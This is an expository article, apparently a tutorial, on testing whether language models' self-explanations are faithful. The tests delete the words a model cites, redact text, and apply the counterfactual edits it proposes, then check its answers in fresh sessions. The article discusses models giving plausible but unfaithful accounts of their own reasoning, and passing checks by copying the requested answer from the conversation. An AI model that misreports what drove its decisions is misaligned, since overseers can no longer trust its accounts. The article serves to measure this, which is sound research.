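# Testing language models' self-explanations by removing the words they cite and applying the edits they propose

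## What these tests check and where they come from

A large language model that has classified a film review, a CV or a patient record will also give reasons for its answer if asked. Researchers call these reasons a self-explanation because the model that gave the answer also wrote the explanation. Many self-explanations are too vague to check. Some, though, name particular words in the input or propose a particular edit to it, and these imply how the model should answer once the input changes. Anyone who can send the model a message can test this by changing the input and asking again.

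A model might classify this invented film review as positive: "A wonderful cast, a clever script, and an ending I did not see coming." When a tester asks which words decided that answer, the model might list "wonderful" and "clever". If that list is right and complete, removing those two words should leave the model unable to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, or at least much less sure. If the answer is still "positive", something missing from the list may have influenced the answer, perhaps the surprise ending.

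The tester can also have the model blank out the words itself. It might return "A [REDACTED] cast, a [REDACTED] script, and an ending I did not see coming." Given only this copy, the model should answer that it cannot tell. The tester can instead ask for a small edit that would change the answer to "negative". If the model returns "A dreadful cast, a clumsy script, and an ending I did not see coming," it should classify that edited review as negative.

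Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, put all three requests to language models. They call the list of words a feature attribution, the blanked-out copy a redaction explanation and the edited review a counterfactual explanation. The second round of questioning, which they call a self-consistency check, changes the input as the explanation suggests and tests whether the model's answer changes as claimed. This round has to happen in a new context window that contains neither the first answer nor the request for an explanation. Otherwise the model may answer "negative" only because the conversation has just asked it for a negative review. This kind of check can't test a reply such as "the reviewer sounds enthusiastic", because the reply doesn't specify anything to delete or edit.

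### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about natural language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the model's answer. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people or matches their own reasons, whether or not it is faithful. "Wonderful" and "clever" are very plausible because most readers would pick the same words, but that is no evidence that the model relied on them. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case there, because nothing about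 it would give the judge a reason to doubt it.

To test plausibility, people can mark the words they would cite themselves, and a program can count the overlap with the words the model cites. But there isn't always one agreed answer to compare against. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a doctor and a layperson will judge the same medical explanation differently, and that annotators of hate speech often disagree about both the label and the reasons for it.

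There is no answer key for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to mark its explanations right or wrong, they would not need the explanations. For much the same reason, nobody can collect a set of explanations known to be faithful to train or score against.

They also rule out two substitutes. The first is scoring against correct labels for the task. A wrong answer needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does, and correct labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. The second is measuring whether users decide better when they see the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation and so perform better with the system,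 although the highlights are unrelated to how it reached its answers.

That leaves the model's behaviour to test. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map, which colours each part of the input by its importance, as a claim about which parts mattered more than others. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the decision and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not. The test relies on what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently. They report the assumption without endorsing it. Ordinary language gives reason for caution, since deleting "not" from "not bad at all" reverses the praise rather than weakening it.

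They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because an explanation is an approximation that leaves things out. So they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a single verdict, and these degrees may differ by model, task and region of the input space. Researchers still disagree about whether a good score on a behavioural test counts as faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the assumptions behind such tests hold for language models.

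### Erasure tests before self-explanations

One early erasure test worked on pictures. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare three algorithms that draw heat-maps over photographs. They took each algorithm's ranking of small image regions, overwrote the regions with random pixels in that order, most relevant first, and recorded the classifier's score for the original class after every step. Their summary measure is the area over the resulting curve:

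AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the average over images of Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k = 0 to L

Here x₀ is the intact image, xₖ is the image after k regions are removed, L is the number of steps and f is the classifier's score. A larger value means the score fell sooner, so the algorithm had ranked the most relevant regions first. The baseline was a random ordering of the regions. Samek and colleagues deliberately kept human judgement out of the measure, because a heat-map shows what the classifier used, which may not match human intuition. For example, a gap where an 8 would have a stroke is evidence that a handwritten digit is a 3, but few people would think to highlight it.

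A serious objection to this procedure is that the score may fall because the input is strange, not because it has lost information. A picture full of random patches looks like nothing in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a classifier trained only on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on the damaged photographs still reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the strangeness of the input.

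Their remedy was to remove the supposedly important pixels from the training set as well, retrain the network from scratch, and then measure the loss of accuracy. They concede that the retrained network is not the one the heat-maps were about. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the procedure has a persistent bias connected with blurriness. Retraining is mostly unavailable for language models behind a commercial interface. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) set aside tests that need it because it is expensive and access is limited. The worry about strange inputs therefore applies to every test that deletes words from a prompt.

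*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is the standard reference for text. This benchmark combines seven datasets, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. It scores a model's chosen passages separately for agreement with the human marks and for faithfulness, the distinction drawn in the previous section. Faithfulness has two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the chosen passage is removed, and the sufficiency drop is how far it falls when only that passage is kept. In the film review, removing "wonderful" and "clever" tests whether they were all the words the model needed, and keeping only those words tests whether they were enough without the rest of the sentence. DeYoung and colleagues trace the shortened copies back to the "contrast examples" of Zaidan and colleagues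 (2007). They do not claim to have found the best measures, and they call the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### Counterfactuals from philosophy to loan decisions

The request for an edit has a different origin, in the philosophy of counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a counterfactual as concerning what is not the case but could or would have been. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) based a theory of causes on such statements. He took from Hume the idea that without the cause the effect would never have existed, and added a rule for when a claim of that form is true. If A is possible, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C.

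David Lewis's book on counterfactuals opens with the claim that kangaroos without tails would topple over, an example that Arregui (2025) takes up in *Counterfactuals*. To judge the claim, one imagines a world as much like this one as the lack of tails permits, so the kangaroos don't also have crutches. A tester asks for a small edit to the review for the same reason. Rewriting the whole review as a complaint would also get a "negative", but it would not show which of the original words had mattered.

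Lewis counts an event as a cause of any effect that would not have happened without it, but he adds that an event can also be a cause when the effect would have happened another way. This qualification applies to deleting words as well as editing them. Suppose that either "wonderful" or "clever" would have been enough for a positive answer. Deleting one of them then changes nothing, although the model may have used both. An unchanged answer after a single deletion is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the word.

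Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions about people. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered one at £45,000. An explanation of this kind gives the values of certain variables that led to a score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the two sets of values differ as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues add that the closest alternative is not always the most useful, since it may depend on something the applicant cannot change, and that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful.

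The counterfactual explanations they propose describe how a decision depends on outside facts, such as a person's income, without trying to convey the system's internal logic. This suits a language model whose weights are secret, because the tester only needs to change the facts and request another decision.

### What changes when the model explains itself

In the older work, explanations came from something other than the model's own account of itself, and many already contained a test. Occlusion, one of the methods that Huang and colleagues compare with self-explanations, defines a word's importance as the change in the model's prediction when that word is missing. LIME, another of those methods, deletes several words at a time and fits a simple linear model to the results. Search algorithms for counterfactuals also test their results. According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*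 (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), these algorithms typically swap keywords, such as "terrible" for "great", and check after each swap whether the decision has moved to the target, so a counterfactual they find has already been tested.

When a model cites "wonderful" and "clever" in a self-explanation, it generates those words as it does any other text, without deleting them from the input to test their effect. The explanation takes very little extra computation because, as Huang and colleagues note, it comes along with the prediction, but whoever receives it has to do all the verification.

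The model might still do well. Madsen and colleagues observe that earlier counterfactuals often came from a separate editing model, which had learned from human explanations and had almost no connection to the classifier. When one model does both jobs, the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle simulate its own classification while it writes. They also suggest another possibility, that a model that labels and edits reviews as a person would may produce edits that work without any knowledge of itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model can simulate its own classification, arguing that it has no access to information about the process behind its earlier answer. A self-consistency check establishes only whether the explanation and the later behaviour agree, so it can't show whether the model simulated itself or simply edited as a person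 would.

### The common form

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the counterfactual test. The same model labels a text, edits it to flip the label, and then labels the edited text. The other tests use deletion or redaction instead of the edit, but follow the same sequence of predicting, explaining, intervening, predicting again and comparing the predictions.

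The model f receives an input x, gives the answer y = f(x), and then writes an explanation e. The tester uses e to derive a changed input x′ and an expected answer y*, then runs f on x′ in a fresh session and compares f(x′) with y*.

The tests differ in where x′ comes from and what y* is. When the explanation is a list of cited words, a program deletes or masks those words to produce x′, and y* is "unknown" or the old answer y with less confidence. If the program instead keeps only the cited words, y* is y. When the explanation is a redaction or a counterfactual, the model produces x′ itself, and y* is "unknown" for a redaction and the answer the tester requested for a counterfactual.

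The input can also be a structured record. Mayne and colleagues imagine a clinician using a model that classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. The model's explanation is that a pressure of 110 would have meant low risk. Then x′ is the same record with the blood pressure changed to 110, and y* is "low risk". The comparison doesn't require the clinician to judge whether the explanation sounds sensible or to know whether the patient is ill.

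## Preparing the task, the first prediction and a fresh session

Before requesting any explanation, a tester needs a task whose answers a program can compare. "Positive" and "negative" are easy to tell apart, and so are two whole numbers, but two summaries of one article can differ in wording and still agree. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, kept to classification and arithmetic problems mainly for this reason. Madsen and colleagues also chose tasks with a short list of possible answers:

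| Dataset | Task | Test items | Text open to change | Allowed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Judge the sentiment of a film review | 25,000 | The review | positive, negative, neutral, unknown |
| bAbI-1 | Say where a person is | 1,000 | The paragraph | the listed places, unknown |
| MCTest | Answer a multiple-choice question about a story | 600 | The story | the listed choices, unknown |
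| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a passage | 277 | The passage | yes, no, unknown |

The question, the choices and the RTE statement stay fixed. Otherwise a model could get a new answer by changing "Where is Mary?" to "Where is John?", which would not show how it had read the paragraph.

Madsen and colleagues ran these tasks on five chat models: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI updates them frequently, so nobody could repeat the experiment on the same version. They also feared that the licence terms could make them liable for damages if they published unflattering results. All five models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the design works with any chat model.

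### One prompt for both predictions

For a film review, the classification prompt asks for the sentiment of the paragraph, warns that the paragraph may contain words marked [REDACTED], lists the four allowed answers and tells the model not to explain. Madsen and colleagues use the same prompt before and after the intervention, even for counterfactuals, which contain no redactions, so only the paragraph differs between the two predictions. If the warning appeared only the second time, the warning itself might change the answer.

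The researchers mark the gaps left by removed words because simply deleting the words can leave ungrammatical sentences, which raises the old concern that the model is reacting to strange input rather than to the missing words. They also allow the answer "unknown" because a model that can no longer tell whether the reviewer liked the film would otherwise have to guess, and if it happened to guess "positive" again, a good explanation would look bad. Earlier erasure tests avoided this problem by measuring a fall in the classifier's score, but many commercial interfaces return only text. Chat models also tend to decline to classify when important information is missing, and a program can count these cases if the model answers "unknown".

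The warning might affect the first prediction. To check, Madsen and colleagues measured the larger Llama 2 model's accuracy with the [REDACTED] warning, with a version that used [REMOVED] instead, and with no warning, and found little difference. Anyone who adapts the prompt to a new task can easily repeat this comparison, since it needs only the original inputs.

The tester still has to turn each reply into a label. One published reply to the question about Mary reads "b) b) Office". Madsen and colleagues extracted the labels with simple rules, then checked each one by hand. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses almost the same prompt but adds an instruction to give a single, concise answer without repetition.

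### What the earlier conversation does to the second answer

The first prediction and the request for an explanation can share a conversation. Mayne and colleagues and Dehghanighobadi and colleagues both ask for the edit right after the model answers. Madsen and colleagues' detailed examples use separate sessions for the classification, the explanation and the check, so the model edits the review without seeing its first answer. The request may then be only an instruction to make the review positive, which hardly asks the model to explain itself. Kalyvas and colleagues compared prompting methods and found that sharing a conversation between these two steps gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 settings.

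The second prediction is another matter, because by then the conversation contains the answer the tester hopes to see. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured how much this matters. They had seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, write counterfactuals for six datasets. They then computed validity, the share of counterfactuals that produce the intended answer, once in a fresh session and once with the earlier turns still in the context window. These are some of the results at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness:

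| Model | Task | Fresh session | Earlier turns kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-27B | GSM8K | 6% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | FolkTexts (income from census data) | 67% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | DiscrimEval (yes/no decisions about people) | 90% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SST2 (film reviews) | 92% | 54% |

All seven models scored higher on GSM8K when they could see the earlier turns, perhaps because they could copy the requested answer. In one problem, a box of sweets ends up weighing 16 pounds. A Llama model solved it correctly, and the tester then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When asked to solve the revised problem in a fresh session, it answered 26. If it had still been able to see the request,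 it could have answered 25 without doing any arithmetic.

Some of the failures behind the very low scores in fresh sessions may just be arithmetic errors. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues told the models to give only the final number, so a model had to solve each revised problem without writing out its working.

Keeping the conversation can also lower the score. On DiscrimEval, validity fell for five of the seven models. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the models stick to their first answer, which is still in the context, but the experiment can't confirm that. Since the bias can raise or lower the score, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

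Some individual scores look unstable. When the models had to list their reasons before editing, Mistral-Small-24B scored 74% on GSM8K in a fresh session and 1% with the earlier turns included. At temperature 0.5, those scores were 1% and 67%, respectively. The rise on GSM8K across all seven models is better evidence than any single pair of scores.

A fresh session can still leak the answer if the tester pastes in the model's commentary along with its edit. Madsen and colleagues remove such commentary, but in one bAbI-1 example the third session includes a sentence of it, stating that a person would now answer "hallway". The model answered "hallway" and passed. In a companion example with nearly the same edit but without that sentence, it answered "office" and failed.

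### The correct label or the model's own answer

The tester has to name a target label when requesting a counterfactual. It can be the opposite of the correct label or the opposite of the model's prediction, and these differ whenever the model is wrong.

Suppose the model wrongly classifies the review "A wonderful cast, a clever script, and an ending I did not see coming" as negative, perhaps because it reads the remark about the ending as a complaint. A tester working from the correct label, "positive", asks for an edit that makes the review negative. The model returns the review unchanged. In a fresh session it again answers "negative", which is the answer the tester's program checks for, so the explanation passes even though the model edited nothing. If the tester had worked from the model's own answer, they would have asked for an edit that makes the review positive, and the unchanged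 review would have failed.

Madsen and colleagues point out that an unchanged review can pass in this way, and they prevent it by discarding every item that the model classified wrongly. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues draw the target at random from the labels the model did not choose. For GSM8K, they set the target by adding a random number from 1 to 10 to the model's answer. They object to earlier studies that put the human label into the prompt without finding out what the model would have said. Kalyvas and colleagues also work from the model's prediction, and they count a pass only when the second prediction differs from the first, so an unchanged review would fail under either scheme.

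Using the model's own answer, right or wrong, seems the better default. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, wrong answers need explaining too, and an explanation is especially useful to someone mistakenly refused a loan. Discarding errors also means that each model is tested on a different set of items. A weak model is tested only on those it found easy, and Madsen and colleagues concede that the remaining items may be unbalanced between the classes. Sometimes there is no correct label, as in the datasets Mayne and colleagues built by listing every combination of a few features, such as age and education. Many of those rows don't describe a real person.

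Madsen and colleagues' filter for correct answers also removes every intact review that the model labels "unknown", since no IMDB review has that as its correct label. The model would probably answer "unknown" to the redacted copies of these reviews as well, and so pass the redaction test whichever words it had cited. A tester who drops the filter has to exclude these reviews from the redaction test separately.

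### Refusals, unusable explanations and the denominator

Some replies cannot be tested. Madsen and colleagues discard refusals such as "As an AI model I cannot do that." Dehghanighobadi and colleagues remove items where the first answer was not one of the options, the edited text is much shorter than it should be, or the model could not list its reasons when asked. Mayne and colleagues try to prevent untestable replies by giving the model the permitted range of each feature and enforcing a fixed output format.

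These rules can change a score more than the explanations do. Take 100 invented reviews. The model classifies 80 of them correctly and gives a usable explanation for 60 of those 80, and 45 of the 60 explanations pass. The tester could report any of these:

- 45/60 = 75%, the pass rate among usable explanations of correct answers
- 45/80 = 56%, the pass rate among all correct answers
- 45/100 = 45%, the pass rate among all the reviews

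Madsen and colleagues report the first kind of figure, which describes the explanations that exist. The second is closer to what someone would experience when asking for an explanation of a correct answer. The third counts the 20 misclassified reviews as failures, although nobody tested them and some might have passed, so it is a lower bound.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. If a second model classifies 95 of the same reviews correctly, gives 90 usable explanations and passes the test on 63 of them, it scores 70%, 66% and 63%. It ranks below the first model on the first measure and above it on the other two.

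This happens in published results. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B produced a counterfactual for only 16% of the DiscrimEval scenarios, and they give its validity as 37%. The 37% must be a share of the counterfactuals it produced, so only about 6% of all the scenarios led to a valid one. Readers can work this out because the paper reports both numbers. A paper that gives only a pass rate should at least state how many items dropped out at each step.

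### Temperature and the check with no intervention

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of one) and drawing from them. The temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model should always take the most likely token, so in theory it should give the same output every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes.

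Even at temperature 0, a model may not give the same answer every time. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), Atil and colleagues ran five models on eight tasks at settings meant to be deterministic, and accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, mentions that testers can't control the hardware behind a hosted model or how the provider batches requests. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0. Mayne and colleagues used it for six of their seven models but had to run OpenAI's o3 at temperature 1.

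Higher temperatures make a single run less reliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses requests and compared single runs with the combined result of five. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Madsen and colleagues took one sample per prompt at temperature 0.1 with a fixed random seed. They copied the other settings from a public chat service so that the results would match what ordinary users see. Fixing the seed lets other researchers reproduce the sample, but it doesn't show how often another sample would have given a different result.

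This matters because a self-consistency check compares two answers, and two answers can differ by chance. The remedy is to run the whole procedure without the intervention. The tester sends each unchanged input twice, in two fresh sessions, and computes

noise rate = (number of items whose two answers differ) / (number of items)

When a test expects a particular new answer, only switches to that answer should count. If 3 of the 60 reviews in the example above switch label without being edited, chance can account for only a few of the 45 passes. If 20 switch, the 75% pass rate is much weaker evidence. In a test that keeps only the cited words, the answer should stay the same, so a random switch produces a false failure rather than a false pass.

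The comparison should use parsed labels, because "Positive" and "The sentiment is positive" are the same answer. It should also use the same number of runs as the test. *LLM4Trust* (2026) uses five runs and defines an inconsistency rate as the share of items whose outputs are not all identical. That is a reasonable measure of stability, but it is higher than the rate at which two runs disagree. If a model calls a review positive 90% of the time and negative otherwise, two runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while five runs include at least one disagreement about 41% of the time. Comparing a five-run rate with an ordinary flip rate would therefore overstate how much chance contributes to the flips.

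Some inputs are also noisier than others. *M-GATE* reports that the variation remaining at temperature 0 occurs in the few items where the model is almost evenly split between two answers. A small edit meant to change the answer may well produce such an item, so the edited copies need repeat runs as much as the originals do. Mayne and colleagues tested whether noise could explain their failed counterfactuals by having Llama 3.3 70B predict incomes under 50 rewordings of the prompt at temperature 1.0. The predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the point where the answer changes. Chance was not the main cause of the failures, since 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed did so under all 50 rewordings.

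With enough runs, the tester can compare rates instead of single answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses 30 responses to measure how often a behaviour occurs in its evaluation, and 10 when generating training data. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 responses and 16 with 10, so small shifts are still hard to detect.

Madsen and colleagues give compute as one reason for taking a single sample, but most of that compute goes to generating explanations. For the larger Llama 2 model on IMDB, they report about 10 hours of inference time for classification and 129 for the counterfactual experiments. The noise check requires repeating only the classifications, which would have added comparatively little time.

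## Asking the model which words or factors mattered

With a first answer recorded, the tester can ask what decided it. The wording of this request matters because it settles what the reply claims, and so what a later deletion could prove wrong. Researchers have mainly used four formats:

| Format | Paraphrased prompt | What the reply claims |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every word | Give each word of the review a number from −1 to 1 for its importance. | How each word compares with every other word |
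| The top k words | Name the three most important words in the review. | These words mattered more than the rest |
| A list of necessary words | List the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. | Without these words, the model can't answer |
| A choice from fixed names | Rank the three client details that most influenced your recommendation, using only names from this list. | These details mattered more than the others on the list |

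Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a score for every word and for lists of the k most important words. Madsen and colleagues asked for the necessary words. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, supplied fixed factor names for two tasks with invented data: recommending a financial advisor to a client and rating how risky a user's prompt is.

Suppose a model cites "wonderful" and "clever" but still answers "positive" without them. The model's claim was wrong if the tester asked for the necessary words, but it may still be right if the tester asked for the two most important words, because the surprise ending could be enough for a positive answer even if it mattered less. A model could also pass by citing most of the review, since Madsen and colleagues set no limit on the length of the list. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues let models cite phrases and whole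 sentences as well as words, which makes it even easier to cite too much.

Huang and colleagues base the number of words they ask for, k, on the length of the review. Their printed formula is k = min(1, ⌊L/5⌋), where L is the number of words in the review and the brackets mean rounding down. That formula never gives more than 1, but their sample prompts ask for three words, so they can't have used it. The review in those prompts has 17 words, and 17/5 rounds down to 3, so they almost certainly meant max(1, ⌊L/5⌋), a fifth of the words but at least one.

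### What a score means

A score is hard to test if it's unclear what it measures. Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT that −1 implied negative sentiment and 1 positive sentiment, so the model could score a word for its own tone rather than for its effect on the answer. In a review that praised a film for its "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", ChatGPT gave "conflicted" −0.5 when it scored the words before classifying the review, and 0.8 when it classified the review first. The classify-first prompt asked how important each word was "to your classification", which may be why the model switched from tone to influence. A program that treated negative scores as evidence against the answer would count "conflicted" against it in the first case and for it in the second.

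The top-k prompts have a similar problem. The model must list the most significant words but rank them from most to least positive, so the first word isn't necessarily the most important. Huang and colleagues sensibly ignore the order when they score these lists.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked models whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. They also asked for a score for each field or word, telling the models what the score represents but deliberately not how to calculate it. They argue that prescribing a method would test whether the model can follow a procedure rather than whether its own explanations are reliable. When asked how they had arrived at their scores, the models gave answers that differed from model to model and were largely inconsistent.

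Pawar and colleagues give the model more guidance, telling it to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome. They also tried four prompts with an explicit procedure, such as drafting an explanation, criticising it and revising it. None consistently brought the cited factors closer to the ones that measurably affected the decision.

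Asking a model to score attributes instead of naming one may not help much. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares both kinds of answer with the attribute that seemed to drive the model's choices, as inferred from its behaviour. The attribute the model named matched the inferred one in 61.0% of cases. A score-based method did better on drug choices (63.3% against 57.4%) but slightly worse on policy (66.7% against 69.7%) and software (54.1% against 55.9%).

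### Explaining before or after the answer

The tester also has to choose whether the model gives its label or its explanation first. If the explanation comes first, it is in the context when the model picks a label, so it can influence that choice. If the label comes first, the explanation can't influence it, but the model can write the explanation to suit the label.

Huang and colleagues tried both orders on 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews. ChatGPT's accuracy was highest when it didn't have to explain anything:

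| Request | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 92% |
| Answer, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then answer | 85% |
| Answer, then top-k words | 83% |
| Top-k words, then answer | 80% |

With 100 sentences, the gap between the two orders is only three sentences in each format. Even if the two prompts disagreed on only those three, chance would make all three favor the same order a quarter of the time. The 12-point gap between the top and bottom rows is harder to attribute to chance.

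Huang and colleagues suggest that scores for single words can't capture the reasoning behind a sentiment judgement, so answers based on them are worse. That can't explain the losses when the answer came first, because ChatGPT had not yet written any scores or lists. Those losses must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Unlike the answer-only prompt, the prompts for full scores included both a request for an explanation and an instruction that the model do its best even if the sentence made no sense.

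These results are now mainly of historical interest. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 263 SST sentences. All four scored 0.98 or 0.99 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight. Brandl and Eberle asked for the label first, and for the supporting words only if the label was correct, so the second request could not affect the label. They acknowledge that the models had probably seen SST in training, but with scores this high, the dataset is of little use for comparing prompts.

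On other tasks, asking for an explanation doesn't consistently lower accuracy. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro support their answers with quotes from a document, using 300 items from each of five datasets. On the three datasets with shorter documents, asking for quotes after the answer raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points compared with not asking for any. Asking for them before the answer lowered it by 1.0 to 3.4 points. Elbakian and Carton conclude that order does not matter, although they report significant differences for GPT-4 on three of the five datasets and none for Gemini.

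The largest gain from explaining first is doubtful. On Evidence Inference, a set of questions about medical trials, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.9% when it gave no quotes to 88.8% when it gave quotes before answering. But the second figure covers only the 179 documents for which GPT-4 returned at least one genuine quote, and the other 121 may have been harder.

The model can also leave out the answer altogether. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers studied models fine-tuned to weigh the attributes of a choice in a particular way. They asked each model to make a decision but report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, so that it couldn't infer the weights from an answer it had just written. They then compared these reports with weights estimated from 5,000 of the model's other choices. This format is harder to use for explaining one particular answer, because the model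 never states that answer.

### A different prompt in effect makes a different model

Huang and colleagues point out that a model's output depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so a new prompt effectively makes a new model. They therefore treat the explanation-first and answer-first prompts as two models and do not compare explanations between them.

The rule of using one prompt for both predictions therefore also applies to the request for an explanation. To measure what "like" contributes to "I really like this movie", Huang and colleagues classify the sentence with and without the word, both times under the prompt that also requests an explanation. The model then writes an unneeded second explanation. A shorter prompt would take less compute but could itself change the answer. In their tests, ChatGPT's accuracy was 92% with the answer-only prompt and 80% with the weakest top-k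 prompt, so its label must have differed on at least 12 of the 100 sentences, even with no words deleted.

Madsen and colleagues don't ask for an explanation in the prompt for either prediction, so the explanation comes from a different prompt than the answer it is supposed to explain. Herrewijnen and colleagues think a faithful explanation requires some separation like this, because asking for reasons may change the decision. They note that even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower accuracy.

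The better choice probably depends on how people will use the model. If a company's system returns only labels, a tester should keep the explanation request out of the classification prompt, because including it would mean testing answers that no customer would receive. If the system shows an explanation with every label, the tester should request both together, as the system does.

### Why the scores are coarse

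The SST sentences had 18.2 words on average, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 different scores per sentence when it explained first and 5.69 when it answered first. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else. A tester who wants to delete the most important word first can't use these scores to choose between "entertainment" and "education". Huang and colleagues broke such ties at random, so part of the ranking they tested did not come from ChatGPT.

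They suspect the model was imitating people, who would say 0.5 or 0.75 but hardly 0.6423. To get finer scores, they put examples with values such as 0.8694 into the prompt. The scores became less round, but few of them were distinct, and ChatGPT tended to copy the examples. In one reply it reused 0.825 for "great" and 0.033 for "the", as in the examples, and gave 0.033 to 15 of the review's 24 words.

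Madsen and colleagues give the model no examples, because there is no ground truth for which explanations are faithful. If the tester writes examples by intuition, the model may learn to reproduce those intuitions.

Coarse scores can be correct, since two words can matter equally. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may also find such scores easier to understand, though they did not test this. But when most words share a score, those words have no order for an experiment to check, so asking for a number for every word may yield little more than a top-k list.

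### Fixed names and stable explanations

Before their main experiment, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 prompt formats, all of which asked for exactly three factors in order of importance. Twelve let the model describe the factors in its own words and differed in their list markers, tone, layout and whether they disclosed the evaluation. The other listed the permitted names, which were either 18 client details, such as age and investible assets, or eight kinds of risk, such as profanity and jailbreak attempts.

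To isolate the effect of the fixed names, the researchers compared that format with one otherwise matching prompt that left the wording free. They submitted the same inputs again and measured

positional instability = (number of positions whose text changed) / 3

| Task | Free wording | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an advisor | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 0.858 | 0.240 |

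With free wording, nearly every position changed between runs, but this measure counts a paraphrase as a change. If the model cites "investible assets" in one run and "the size of the client's portfolio" in the next, the position counts as unstable even though the factor is the same. Some of the improvement therefore comes from easier matching, and the figures don't show how much. The remaining instability may also overstate the disagreement between runs, since a model that names the same three factors but swaps the first two scores 0.667.

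Fixed names prevent the model from citing anything the tester left off the list. If the order of the advisors in the prompt affected the recommendation, for example, no permitted answer would reveal it. The risk task also leaves little room for variation, since each prompt contains only three or four kinds of risk and the model has to name three.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. A model that cited financial goals, age and investible assets for every client would have an instability of zero, regardless of what drove each recommendation. Pawar and colleagues say that reproducibility is a reason to use fixed names, not evidence that the explanations are right. When they later changed the factors one by one, the results agreed only partly with the cited rankings.

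An explanation that changes between runs can still be partly right. If either "wonderful" or "clever" is enough for a positive answer, a model that cites one word in the first run and the other in the second has named a real influence both times. Herrewijnen and colleagues advise against treating a single run as definitive. Requesting the explanation several times and testing each version shows how much the result depends on the explanation tested.

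### Matching the cited words to the input

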